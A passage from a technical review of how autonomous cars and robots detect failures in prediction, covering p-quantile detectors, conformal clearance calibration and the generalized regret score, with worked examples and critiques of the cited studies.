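If the predicted costs had matched reality, a rule that flags the top 35% should have flagged at least 35% of ordinary horizons, but it flagged 8.4%. The actual costs in ordinary driving must usually have been low compared with the predicted ones, perhaps partly because the car keeps replanning and so avoids trouble that its earlier plan would have run into. The 35% figure is specific to this predictor, planner and dataset, and there's little reason to expect it to be right elsewhere.

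False alarms typically occurred when road users were close to the car and the forecasts had little spread, so a small deviation was enough to outrank the samples. The typical miss was a wrong forecast with a wide spread, which included enough bad futures that the actual one did not stand out.

A smaller experiment suggests how alarms vary with context. The researchers gave the car a ten-second plan in 651 scenarios and let it replan only after an alarm, with $p$ fixed at 0.25. On average, it replanned every 3.55 seconds when following another vehicle, 4.49 seconds in dense traffic, and about 5.2 seconds when stopping at a light or at a pick-up point. They attribute the difference to more harmful prediction errors in the busier scenes. That may be right, but busier scenes also have more road users to check, which alone would produce more alarms.

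The detector can also search old driving logs for interesting moments. Farid and colleagues applied it to 3,890 prediction horizons from nuPlan and nuScenes, all from human driving without collisions. A human driver's cost function isn't available, so they substituted a weighted sum of time to collision and distance to others. This substitution could also work for a generative planner, though someone would have to choose the terms. The two preset versions flagged 5.4% and 6.4% of horizons, while time to collision with a one-second threshold flagged 17.4% and likelihood flagged 58.5%. In one case the detector flagged, a pedestrian at a crosswalk moved quickly towards the car after the predictor had forecast that they would stand still. The logs had no labels, so the percentages measure how selective each method was, not how often it was right. They also pool the two datasets, so we can't tell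 whether the alarm rate was similar in both.

### The same idea for perception failures

A robot can also go wrong because it misperceives the present. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, study faults such as missed cars, ghost obstacles and wrong speeds. Suppose the radar detects a car that the camera missed, and the perception system goes with the camera. A separate fault detector notices the disagreement, and the method constructs a plausible alternative scene that includes the car. It then samples futures for both scenes. If $A$ is a cost from the perceived scene and $B$ a cost from the alternative one, the risk is

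$$\mathcal{R}(p) = P(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta), \qquad \theta = \Phi_A^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi_A^{-1}(p)$ is the $p$-quantile of the costs in the perceived scene, so $\theta$ adapts to the scene.

The method can sample $A$ and $B$ separately but not jointly, so it can only calculate a range for the risk. If $v$ is the share of $B$ at or below $\theta$, the lower limit is $1 - \min(p, v)/p$. In the experiments, the monitor raised an alarm when this limit, with an allowance for sampling error, exceeded 0.9. Roughly, at least 90% of the costs in the alternative scene had to be higher than nearly all those in the perceived scene.

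Antonante and colleagues tested this on 100 nuPlan scenarios with deliberate perception faults, 24 of which ended in a collision. With $p = 0.99$, the monitor caught 22 of the 24 and raised five false alarms. A monitor with a fixed threshold on the probability of collision also caught 22, but it flagged about 57 of the 76 harmless scenarios. Both monitors had access to the alternative scene, so the improvement came from how they used it. This is good evidence for a threshold that changes with the scene.

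The test was easier than real driving, though, because its alternative scenes were the true scenes with a little random noise. A real car would have to construct them from its own faulty sensors. The number of false alarms also depended on $p$, rising from five to 19 when $p = 0.90$. The formal guarantee doesn't cover the best result, because with 1,000 samples the allowance for sampling error is 0.039, which is too large to put any upper limit on a 99th percentile. Taken literally, the published formula could never raise an alarm at that setting, so the code presumably uses an approximation.

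### When the forecasts are the problem

The main objection to the *p*-quantile detector is that its reference distribution comes from the same model it is meant to check. An overconfident predictor produces narrowly spread samples, so harmless surprises can rank above them and trigger false alarms. A vague predictor spreads its samples so widely that even a crash may not trigger an alarm. For example, at $n = 1$, the detector would miss a real collision if just two of the predictor's 100 samples contained a worse one.

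Nakamura and colleagues ran the detector on 96 simulated driving scenes, and it flagged every one. They think distribution shift caused this. Their predictor was trained on nuScenes, and the simulated drivers behaved differently, so the actual rewards may have differed greatly from the predicted ones. That is plausible, since the predictor's displacement error was also much higher in the simulator. They later fine-tuned the predictor on simulated traffic but report no second run of the detector, which would have tested the explanation. Repeated checking may also have contributed, if a single alarm was enough to flag a whole 20-second scene.

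So the same kind of ranking put ordinary driving too low in one study and apparently too high in the other. A cut-off based on this ranking adapts to the scene only as well as the predictor does.

Nakamura and colleagues wanted to know which scenes the wrong predictions had harmed, and an alarm in all 96 doesn't identify them. The alarms could still be correct in the sense that every scene was unfamiliar to the predictor, and a robot can use that information. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), for example, pairs a trajectory predictor with a safe fallback controller for unfamiliar conditions.

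The comparison also put the detector at a slight disadvantage because it used only a yes-or-no label for each scene, while the nuPlan test had varied the rank needed for an alarm. Counting alarms or requiring a higher rank might have separated some of the scenes. Neither change would work if the actual costs were above all the samples, because every scene would have the same top rank.

### Correcting the forecasts with real outcomes

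A more promising approach is to keep the forecasts but measure how wrong they tend to be. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) does this for clearance, the smallest gap between the robot car and anyone else over the next four seconds. The method predicts the clearance of the planned path, then records how much the prediction overstated the actual clearance. Conformal calibration finds a correction $\hat q$ large enough to cover at least 90% of such errors. In a new session, the car uses the predicted clearance minus $\hat q$ as a lower limit on the actual clearance.

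This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, as long as the new session is exchangeable with the calibration sessions. Bad forecasts lead to a larger correction, and so do road users that the predictor leaves out, because the real clearance includes them.

Chang and Ahmed used 300 nuPlan driving sessions, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with half for calibration and half for testing. A clearance based on a single forecast needed a correction of 1.43 m. The corrected limit held in 93.3% of test sessions, but only 68.7% of planned paths had a limit of zero or more, meaning no predicted contact. When they instead averaged the worst 10% of sampled clearances, the correction fell to 0.03 m, the limit held in 96.7% of sessions, and 87.3% of paths had a limit of zero or more. Calibration kept the limit valid, and the better summary of the forecasts made it much more useful.

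They also calibrated each city separately, with 50 sessions for calibration and 50 for testing.

| City | Correction, single forecast | Paths that passed | Correction, worst 10% of samples | Paths that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.66 m | 88% | 0.24 m | 90% |
| Pittsburgh | 0.15 m | 92% | 0.03 m | 90% |
| Singapore | 2.70 m | 60% | 0.02 m | 88% |

For the single forecast, the correction was 18 times as large in Singapore as in Pittsburgh, so a correction from one city can be badly wrong for another. This doesn't show that Singapore is harder to predict, because with 50 calibration sessions the correction depends on the few largest errors, and several large errors account for the Singapore figure. The guarantee for the pooled data covers the mix of cities as a whole, not any single city. It applies to the planned path in recorded traffic, and Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee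 for closed-loop driving.

Engineers could correct the *p*-quantile detector in a similar way, by recording how far the actual cost exceeded the predicted cut-off in earlier acceptable runs and then raising the cut-off enough to cover most of those runs. In a case like the 96 simulated scenes, this could reduce the alarms to a useful number. But the detector would then need data from the new setting, and much of its appeal was that it didn't need any. A fixed correction also brings back the problem of units, because planning costs, unlike metres of clearance, have no common scale.

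Other methods leave the forecasts out of the comparison. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) asks a model that takes images and text whether a planned path is safe, then calibrates the answers to limit how many unsafe paths the model misses. After the run is over, Nakamura and colleagues use what people actually did to work out what the robot should have done.

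## What changes when a reward gap becomes a probability gap?

Nakamura and colleagues judge a run in hindsight by rescoring the robot's candidate plans at each moment it replanned, using the recorded human movements instead of the forecasts. Regret is the gap between the best of those plans and the one the robot carried out. They measure this gap first in reward and then in probability, hoping that a probability gap will mean the same thing in every deployment context. It only partly does, for reasons that matter when setting a threshold on it.

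### Canonical and generalized regret

Let $\hat a^H_t$ be what the people did from time step $t$ onwards, and let $\hat a^R_t$ be the plan the robot carried out. Leaving out the state and the context to keep the formula short, canonical regret is

$$D_t = \max_{a} R(a, \hat a^H_t) - R(\hat a^R_t, \hat a^H_t)$$

where $a$ ranges over the robot's candidate plans. If the best candidate would have earned a reward of 5 and the robot earned 3, its canonical regret is 2.

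Generalized regret has the same form, with probabilities in place of rewards:

$$G_t = \max_{a} P(a \mid \hat a^H_t) - P(\hat a^R_t \mid \hat a^H_t)$$

Here $P$ is the hindsight distribution, the planner's distribution over robot actions given what the people around the robot actually did. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) call it "calibrated regret" in *A General Calibrated Regret Metric for Detecting and Mitigating Human-Robot Interaction Failures*, an earlier version of the same paper. In their experiments, they score a scene by averaging $G_t$ over its time steps.

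Neither score penalises a harmless error. In the case where the parked cars never pulled out, driving past them was still the best plan in hindsight, so both regrets are zero.

Both scores also assume, as Nakamura and colleagues state, that the planner picks the best plan for the forecasts it receives. If it doesn't, a planning mistake looks like a prediction failure. The scores also assume that people would have moved the same way whatever the robot did. If a robot car slows down and the driver behind brakes in response, the replay keeps that braking even for candidate plans in which the robot never slowed. The hindsight calculation therefore leaves out reactions that the predictor models.

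### From rewards to probabilities

A reward-based planner has rewards but no probabilities. Nakamura and colleagues convert one into the other with the Luce–Shepard choice rule, which comes from mathematical psychology. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, explain its origin. Under Luce's axiom of choice, every option has a positive desirability, and the probability that someone chooses it is its share of the total desirability. Taking desirability to be the exponential of reward gives

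$$P(a \mid \hat a^H) = \frac{e^{R(a,\,\hat a^H)}}{\sum_{j} e^{R(a_j,\,\hat a^H)}}$$

where the sum covers all the candidate plans. Each unit of lost reward divides a plan's probability by $e$, or about 2.72. Three plans with rewards of 0, −1 and −2 get probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so a robot that took the second one has a generalized regret of 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42.

The rule's probabilities only measure how good each plan was compared with the others on offer. The robot always takes the plan that looks best at the time, so 0.245 doesn't mean that it would take the second plan about a quarter of the time.

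The exponential keeps rewards in order, so the plan with the highest reward also has the highest probability, and generalized regret is zero exactly when canonical regret is zero. For any one decision, the two scores also rank the robot's possible mistakes identically. They can rank mistakes differently only when the mistakes come from different situations, but a threshold that has to work across contexts must compare such mistakes.

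### The truck and the intersection

Nakamura and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two scenes from their driving simulator. In the first, the robot car is behind a stopped truck. Its predictor forecasts that the truck will start moving, and the robot car changes lanes into the truck. In the second, the robot car approaches an intersection where another car has stopped. The predictor forecasts that the other car will stay stopped, and the robot car swerves off the road to avoid it. The other car drives on, so the swerve was needlessly aggressive, but the robot car gets through safely.

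| Scene | What happened | Canonical regret | Generalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped truck | Lane change into the truck | 11.4 | 0.56 |
| Intersection | Unnecessary but safe swerve | 11.7 | 0.34 |

The safe swerve has slightly higher canonical regret than the crash, but the crash has much higher generalized regret, which matches how most people would rank the two. Nakamura and colleagues take this as evidence that normalising by the alternatives in each scene puts decisions from different contexts on the same scale.

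### Where the 0.56 and 0.34 come from

The definitions above are enough to work out why the two scenes separate. Write $p^*$ for the hindsight probability of the best plan. The plan the robot took has a reward lower by $D$, so the Luce–Shepard rule gives it a probability of $p^* e^{-D}$. Subtracting one from the other,

$$G = p^* - p^* e^{-D} = p^*\left(1 - e^{-D}\right)$$

The factor in brackets depends only on how much reward the robot lost. It rises quickly, to 0.63 at a gap of 1, 0.95 at a gap of 3 and 0.993 at a gap of 5. For the truck and the intersection it is 0.99999 in both cases, which leaves

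$$G \approx p^*$$

So the best plan must have had a probability of about 0.56 in the truck scene and 0.34 at the intersection. The crash gets the higher score because one plan stood out more clearly from the other candidates there. The plan the robot chose barely affects the score. If the robot had chosen a plan with a reward gap of 5 or 500 instead of hitting the truck, the score would still have been 0.56.

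To see what makes $p^*$ large or small, let $d_j$ be the reward gap between the best plan and candidate $j$. Then

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

The best plan adds 1 to the sum, a plan almost as good adds nearly 1, and a much worse plan adds almost nothing, so the sum is a rough count of the good plans. It is about 1.8 in the truck scene and 2.9 at the intersection.

The published numbers are consistent with this account but can't confirm it. The example's figure marks the rewards of the best plan and the executed plan in each scene. Those two rewards determine $D$, but $p^*$ also depends on all the other candidates.

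The rule as printed has no temperature (a number that divides the rewards before the exponential is taken), and the calculation assumes there is none. A temperature of 10, for example, would lower the bracket to 0.68 for the truck and 0.69 for the intersection. But the intersection has the larger reward gap, so its bracket is at least as large as the truck's at any temperature. If both scenes use the same temperature, the higher score for the crash can only come from $p^*$.

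It also assumes that the canonical and generalized values for each scene describe the same single time step. The figure supports this, since it shows one decision per scene. The 0.56 is unlikely to be an average over a whole scene, because the three high-regret scenes held out for testing averaged only 0.034. If the values were sums over many steps, the formula would still hold at each step but not for the totals, and smaller gaps spread over several steps could lead to a different conclusion.

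### The reward scale is still there

Normalisation ought to remove canonical regret's dependence on the scale of the rewards, and it doesn't. With the second of three plans taken, the scores are:

| Rewards of the three plans | Canonical regret | Generalized regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0, −1, −2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0, −10, −20 | 10 | 1.00 |

The robot faces the same choice and makes the same mistake in all three rows, but a threshold of 0.4 flags only the last two. The division in the Luce–Shepard rule cancels any constant added to all the rewards, but canonical regret already does that because it is a difference. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant still changes the probabilities, because the multiplier stays in the exponent. So although generalized regret always has the same range, 0.42 on a crowded highway need not be as bad as 0.42 on an empty one.

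A temperature that adapts to the context, such as the standard deviation of the candidates' rewards in that scene, would cancel the multiplier. All three rows then score 0.51. But a single terrible candidate can distort the result. Adding a fourth plan with a reward of −100 to the middle row raises the standard deviation from 0.8 to 43, and the score for the same mistake falls from 0.51 to 0.008. With no temperature, the extra plan would have made no visible difference. A measure of spread that ignores extremes, such as the range of the middle half of the rewards, would be more stable, but it would still depend on which plans the planner considered.

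The cap at 1 causes a different difficulty, because it compresses large differences in regret. Suppose a delivery robot is at a crossing, and its predictor correctly estimates a 10% chance that a pedestrian will step out. Going ahead earns 0 if the pedestrian stays and −100 if they step out, while waiting earns −2 either way. The expected reward is −10 for going and −2 for waiting, so the robot should wait. Nine times out of ten, the pedestrian stays and going would have been better in hindsight. The robot's canonical regret is then 2 and its generalized regret is 0.76. If the robot had gone ahead and hit the pedestrian, its canonical regret would have been 98 and its generalized regret 1.00.

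The robot was right to wait, and its forecast was as good as it could be, yet its generalized score is three-quarters of the score for hitting someone. Any regret measured in hindsight will penalise sensible caution, but canonical regret keeps that penalty far below the one for the collision. Nakamura and colleagues write that high regret arises only when a misprediction blindsides the planner. This is true when forecasts are confident and one plan is right, but not when the robot hedges sensibly against an uncertain future.

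Compression also changes how much severe and minor errors count in a scene's average. A single time step can add at most 1 to the total, however bad the crash, so three steps at 0.42 outweigh it by adding 1.26. Canonical regret has the opposite weakness, because one large collision penalty can outweigh everything else in the scene. Nakamura and colleagues also tried ranking scenes by their worst single step, which would stop a long run of minor mistakes from outweighing a brief serious one.

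### A crash with several ways out

If a robot takes a plan with a reward of −10 when every alternative has a reward of 0, its generalized regret is 1.00 with one alternative, 0.50 with two, and 0.33 with three. Its canonical regret is 10 in all three cases.

A threshold of 0.4 flags the first two robots and misses the third, even though the third had the most ways to avoid the trouble and its mistake is, if anything, harder to excuse. When $m$ plans tie for best, each has a probability of at most $1/m$, so the score can't exceed $1/m$, whatever the robot did.

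When reward gaps are converted to probability gaps, a small mistake can score higher than a large one. Suppose a robot in a narrow corridor has only two plans, with rewards of 0 and −1. If it takes the worse one and hesitates slightly, it scores 0.46. A robot that hits someone in an open plaza, where it had twenty equally good ways around, scores at most 0.05. Both scores come from applying the rule exactly as published to reward-based planners. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the plaza collision would also flag the hesitation in the corridor.

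The effect could systematically distort comparisons between contexts. Having many similar good plans lowers scores, so open spaces and wide roads tend to score lower than tight spaces, which offer few such plans.

### Which plans count as options

In the driving experiments of Nakamura and colleagues, the candidate plans come from the planner in *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (Chen, Karkus and colleagues, 2023). The planner builds a tree of short trajectory segments that the car can physically follow, and each route through the tree is one candidate plan. In the regret experiments, it samples these segments at random.

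The number of samples affects the score. If an engineer copied every candidate once, each plan's probability would halve, and so would the gap between any two plans. A score of 0.56 would become 0.28, although the robot's behaviour and its real options had not changed. Doubling the number of random samples has roughly the same effect. As the number of plans grows to infinity, each plan's probability approaches zero, and so does the regret. A threshold on generalized regret therefore depends on the number of candidates used to set it.

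Canonical regret is much less sensitive. Copies don't affect it, and extra samples change it only if one of them beats the previous best.

Missing candidates are a problem for both scores. If the planner never samples a plan that stops behind the truck, every candidate may end in a collision. The plan that hits the truck most gently could then be the best candidate, and choosing it would give zero regret. Evaluators can reduce this risk by calculating regret over a larger set of candidates than the planner had, but a poor set of options then also counts as a failure, which makes it harder to tell whether the predictor was at fault.

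Research on learning rewards from people's choices has run into a similar problem. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a robot that infers what someone wants from the option they chose, but is wrong about what else they could have chosen. Some of these errors are provably neutral on average, but most do harm, and in the worst case the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. The effect on generalized regret also depends on which plans are added or omitted. Adding a hopeless plan leaves it almost unchanged, adding a good one dilutes it, and omitting the only good one can hide a crash.

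### Counting similar plans once

Near-duplicates are harder to handle than exact copies because one manoeuvre may have many versions and another only a few. The tree is likely to produce them, since two routes with the same first segment are identical until they branch.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between passing an obstacle on the left or the right. If the two paths are equally good, the Luce–Shepard rule gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right that are almost the same as the first lowers the probability of going left to 0.25. Economists have discussed this weakness of Luce's axiom since at least 1960, when Gerard Debreu wrote about it.

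Their remedy is to divide each option's weight by the number of options that resemble it. If $s(a, a_j)$ measures how similar two plans are, the adjusted rule, which they call LESS, is

$$P(a) \propto \frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_j s(a, a_j)}$$

The similarity is highest for plans with identical features, such as their distance from an obstacle, and falls off smoothly as the features diverge. A bandwidth sets how quickly it falls. (For a continuous range of plans, an integral replaces the sum.)

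In a test of the rule, people chose routes across a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. A separate group saw the same grid with two extra routes on the right, and 41% went left. That figure differed significantly from the Luce–Shepard prediction of 23% but not from the LESS prediction of 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, though, so the extra routes may still have had a modest effect.

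A second experiment is closer to the regret problem because the researchers varied the random set of candidate trajectories. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers inferred each person's preferences from a single demonstration. They repeated the inference with ten random sets at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the standard rule's conclusions varied more from set to set than LESS's did for sets of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories. There was no significant difference for sets of 300 or more. When the researchers combined all twelve demonstrations, LESS's conclusions varied more.

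For regret, a large set of candidates would likewise make the best plan's reward more repeatable, but it would also shrink the probability gap. Engineers also can't simply put LESS into the regret formula. Suppose a robot has one plan that passes an obstacle on the left, three near-identical plans that pass it on the right, and one plan that crashes. The crash has a reward of −10, and the other four plans each have a reward of 0.

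| Way of assigning probabilities | Score if it crashes | Score if it passes on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Luce–Shepard, separate plans | 0.25 | 0 |
| LESS, separate plans | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| LESS, with similar plans added together | 0.50 | 0 |

LESS corrects the crash score to what it should be for two distinct ways out. But it gives the left-hand plan a probability of 0.5 and each right-hand plan only 0.17, so a robot that passes well on the right now has a regret of 0.33. Adding the probabilities within each group removes this false regret. Merging near-identical plans before applying the Luce–Shepard rule gives the same result more simply.

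Someone still has to decide which plans count as similar. Two paths ten centimetres apart can be nearly the same plan on an empty road, but next to a pedestrian one may be a near miss and the other a collision. A similarity measure based only on position would merge them, so the measure also needs features such as clearance. Merging also doesn't help when the alternatives are truly different, so a robot that crashes when it could have braked, gone left or gone right still scores only 0.33.

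### Two other scores from the same distribution

One way to remove $p^*$ is to divide by it:

$$\text{ratio score} = 1 - \frac{P(\hat a^R)}{P(a^*)} = 1 - e^{-D}$$

where $a^*$ is the best plan in hindsight. Only two plans enter the calculation, so other candidates have no effect, whether they are duplicates or real alternatives. All three of the robots that took the −10 plan score 1.00.

The equation also shows a drawback of the ratio, which is that the reward scale matters as much as it did before for a reward-based planner. For such a planner, the ratio is canonical regret compressed into the range from 0 to 1. At a single time step, a threshold of 0.4 on the ratio flags exactly the same decisions as a threshold of 0.51 on lost reward. The intersection again ranks slightly above the truck.

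A different option is to add up the hindsight probability of every plan better than the one taken:

$$\text{better-plan mass} = \sum_{a:\, P(a) > P(\hat a^R)} P(a)$$

This score resembles the ranking Farid and colleagues used, except that it compares the robot's own plans instead of the possible futures of other road users. Copying every candidate plan doesn't change the score, because each probability halves while the number of plans doubles. Random sampling is therefore much less of a problem, and the score converges as the number of samples grows.

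The probability gap handles near-ties poorly, because a plan that is worse by a hundredth of a unit of reward gets no credit for being nearly as good. When many plans are sampled, several will often be slightly better than the robot's, and the robot may then get a high failure score for behaviour that nobody would call a failure.

The table applies all four scores to the same small cases. The robot takes the plan in bold.

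| Rewards | Canonical regret | Generalized regret | Ratio score | Better-plan mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, **−1**, −2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0, **−10**, −20 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, **−10** | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, **−10** | 10 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, **−0.01** | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

In the last row, generalized regret and the ratio both correctly show that the loss is trivial, while the better-plan mass is 0.75. In the row above it, generalized regret is the only score bounded by 1 that understates the mistake.

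Neither alternative score distinguishes the truck scene from the intersection scene. The ratio is 0.99999 in both, and with up to a thousand candidates the better-plan mass would be above 0.99 in both. By these scores, the robot made a clear mistake each time. Judging which mistake was worse requires information about severity, which in a reward-based planner has to come from the reward.

The example arguably points to a fault in the reward function. The same weights apply in both scenes, and under them, hitting a truck loses about as much reward as swerving unnecessarily. A heavier collision penalty would separate the two in canonical regret without using probabilities. But it would also change how the robot drives, so engineers can't adjust it only to make the failure scores neater. They could keep a second reward function for evaluation, though regret would then partly measure the disagreement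 between the two functions.

### The case for normalising by context

Nakamura and colleagues have good reason to compare a decision with its alternatives. A loss of 11 can be severe in a scene where most plans' rewards differ by less than 1, and unremarkable where they differ by 50. Canonical regret uses only two rewards, so it can't distinguish these cases. Nobody tuned the reward in their experiments to make a loss at an intersection comparable with a loss behind a truck.

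$p^*$ adds a measure of how much the choice of plan mattered. A planner needs accurate forecasts to find the only plan that works, but a poor forecast is less likely to do damage when many plans work. Nakamura and colleagues wanted to collect scenes for retraining a predictor, and it makes sense to prioritize scenes with few good options for that purpose. These scenes may also tend to be the dangerous ones. Behind a stopped truck, for example, many of the plans that keep moving forward end in a collision, so few plans are good and $p^*$ is high. Generalized regret could therefore be a useful way to rank scenes in ordinary traffic, even though the formula doesn't measure the severity of the robot's mistake once the gap is large.

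A runtime monitor or safety audit has a different purpose, and should count a collision as a failure whether the robot had one way to avoid it or twenty. Engineers can serve both purposes by recording $D$ and $p^*$ separately for each decision. They could first use the lost reward, with a temperature suited to the context, to decide whether the robot made a real mistake, and then use $p^*$ to decide which mistakes to study first. A single threshold on a value that combines $D$ and $p^*$ can't distinguish a small mistake in a tight spot from a serious one in the open.

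The separation is easy for a reward-based planner because $D$ is available. A generative planner supplies only probabilities, so an evaluator can calculate only a difference or ratio between them.

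## How is the score computed when the planner has no reward function?

A reward-based planner needs the Luce–Shepard rule to turn rewards into probabilities. A generative planner can skip that step because it learns a probability distribution directly. If one network generates the robot's and the person's paths together, it has learned how often each pair of paths occurs. An evaluator can then calculate how likely each robot path is, given the path the person actually followed. This gives the hindsight distribution, and generalized regret is again the gap in probability between its most likely action and the action taken.

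### From pairs of paths to a hindsight probability

Let $P(a^R, a^H \mid c)$ be the model's joint distribution over robot and human paths, where $c$ is what the planner knew at the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a^R \mid \hat a^H, c) = \frac{P(a^R, \hat a^H \mid c)}{\int P(a, \hat a^H \mid c)\, da}$$

The numerator is the likelihood the model assigns to this robot path together with what the person did. The denominator is the sum of this likelihood over every path the robot could have taken.

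Suppose a robot can go to its goal, off to one side, or to a backup location straight ahead. From the person's heading, the planner gives a 90% chance that they will block the goal and a 10% chance that they will walk straight ahead. Its joint probabilities are:

| | Robot goes to its goal | Robot goes straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocks the goal | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Person walks straight ahead | 0.10 | 0.00 |

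The robot goes straight ahead, which looks safest, but the person does too, and they collide. Only the bottom row now matters. Going to the goal has a hindsight probability of 0.10/0.10 = 1 and going straight ahead has 0, so the regret is 1.

Dividing by the row total keeps a wrong forecast of *how often* people do something from distorting the score, as long as the model has learned what the robot should do when they do it. If the planner had given the person only a 1% chance of walking straight ahead, the calculation would have been 0.01/0.01, with the same result.

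### Three encounters with a small robot

Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a lidar and a depth camera. Its planner is a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), an encoder-decoder network with six discrete codes in the middle. The encoder takes the person's heading and the robot's goal and assigns a probability to each code. The planner draws a code and adds a little noise, and the decoder turns the result into a pair of six-step paths at two steps per second.

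The researchers trained the model on 10,000 simulated pairs of paths generated with simple rules. The person goes left, right or straight ahead, depending on the initial cue. The robot goes to its goal unless that would bring it close to the person, in which case it goes to the other location 80% of the time. The person's three directions and the robot's two destinations make six outcomes, and the researchers initialised the six codes so that each would tend to match one outcome.

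This planner can produce samples but doesn't report their probabilities, so Nakamura and colleagues estimated them:

1. They sampled the planner 250 times.
2. They fitted a kernel density estimate, which puts a small smooth bump on each sample and adds up the bumps.
3. They integrated this density over a small neighbourhood of the recorded pair of paths, because any exact path has probability zero.
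4. They divided by the total for the person's recorded path, taken over all robot paths.
5. They repeated the calculation for a preset list of robot paths and took the highest result as the probability of the best action.

If the list lacks a path close to the true best one, the regret comes out too low.

The collision scored 0.307, while the two harmless encounters scored 0.078 and 0.053. In the collision, much as in the example above, the planner wrongly predicted that the person would block the goal.

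The harmful encounter therefore stands out without anyone having to write a reward function. But one run of each kind can't establish an error rate. The difference between 0.078 and 0.053 may well be noise, since an estimated probability near 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.03 even if all 250 samples had been relevant.

The collision score is also surprisingly low. Under the rules that generated the training data, a robot always goes to its goal when the goal is clear, so a perfect model of destinations alone would have given the collision a score of 1. One likely reason is that the calculation counts only paths close to the best path, not every path that leads to the same place.

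### A robot with a faulty sensor

In a toy study, Nakamura and colleagues applied the score to a perception failure. A simulated robot heads for one flag, or for another if its sensor reports an obstacle in the way. The planner is a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative network that takes the sensor reading as an input, again trained on 10,000 paths. They ran it four times, using a correct and a false reading both with an obstacle and without one.

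The evaluator gives the planner the true state of the obstacle and checks how likely the executed path was. It doesn't need a joint model because no person is involved. The researchers drew 500 paths for each sensor reading and had the robot follow their average. They estimated the density separately at each time step, integrated it within ±0.1 of the executed and most likely actions, and averaged the regret over time. Regret was very low in both runs with a correct reading and much higher in both runs with a false one.

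So the score can cover components other than the predictor, provided that someone later finds out what was really there. This case was easy, though, with two clearly separate behaviours. If the robot could pass an obstacle on either side, the average path might run straight into it. Scoring each time step separately also ignores whether the steps belong together, so a path that starts on the left and ends on the right can look likely at every step even if the planner never produces it.

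### Neighbourhood width

The size of the neighbourhood can change the score more than the robot's behaviour does. For example, suppose the hindsight distribution for a single steering value is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the robot's action is 0.2 (two standard deviations) from the most likely value. The ratio score in the last column is one minus the ratio of the executed action's probability to the best action's.

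| Half-width | Probability near the best action | Probability near the executed action | Generalized regret | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.683 | 0.157 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.954 | 0.500 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The robot's action is the same in every row. A very narrow neighbourhood contains almost no probability wherever it is, and a very wide one contains both actions, so the regret approaches zero in both cases. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the action at a half-width of 0.1 but miss it at 0.01. The ratio score converges as the neighbourhood shrinks, so it is the safer choice when there is no good reason to use a particular width.

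A fixed width also makes scores hard to compare across contexts. If the standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 0.1, perhaps because people leave the robot more room, an action two standard deviations off would score 0.17 at a half-width of 0.1. That is a third of the score an equally unusual action gets when the standard deviation is 0.1. Scaling the width to the local spread would correct this.

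The maximum possible score also falls as paths get longer. A half-width of one standard deviation captures 68% of the probability for one number, but only about 10% for six independent numbers, so even the worst six-step path would score at most 0.10. Averaging over time steps, as in the sensor study, avoids this but ignores how the steps are related.

### When the person does something rare

The row total cancels out in theory, but an evaluator has to estimate it, and mispredictions tend to involve behaviour to which the planner assigned a low probability. If the planner assigns the person's behaviour a 2% chance, only about five of the 250 samples show it. An estimate of 0.8 from five samples has a standard error of about 0.18. If the chance is 0.1%, there is a 78% probability that none of the samples show it.

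The density estimate still produces a distribution in that case, using the outer edges of the bumps. If the bumps are normal curves and the two nearest samples are 3 and 3.5 bandwidths from what the person did, the nearer one gets 84% of the weight. At 10 and 10.5 bandwidths, it gets 99%. As the person's behaviour moves further from the samples, the "hindsight distribution" therefore reduces to what the robot did in a single sample, and it appears certain.

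Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that data far outside the training distribution could give poor regret estimates, and they suggest adding an anomaly detector. Generative models can give unfamiliar inputs a high likelihood, so flagging the score only when the model gives the person's path a low likelihood could miss such data.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. The model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to new photographs of the familiar kind. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.46, where lower means more likely. Two other kinds of generative model gave similar results. However, a model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihood to the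 photographs.

A robot path has far fewer dimensions than an image, so the problem may be milder. An alarm triggered by low likelihood still needs testing on unfamiliar paths before anyone relies on it.

### The most likely path may be unusual

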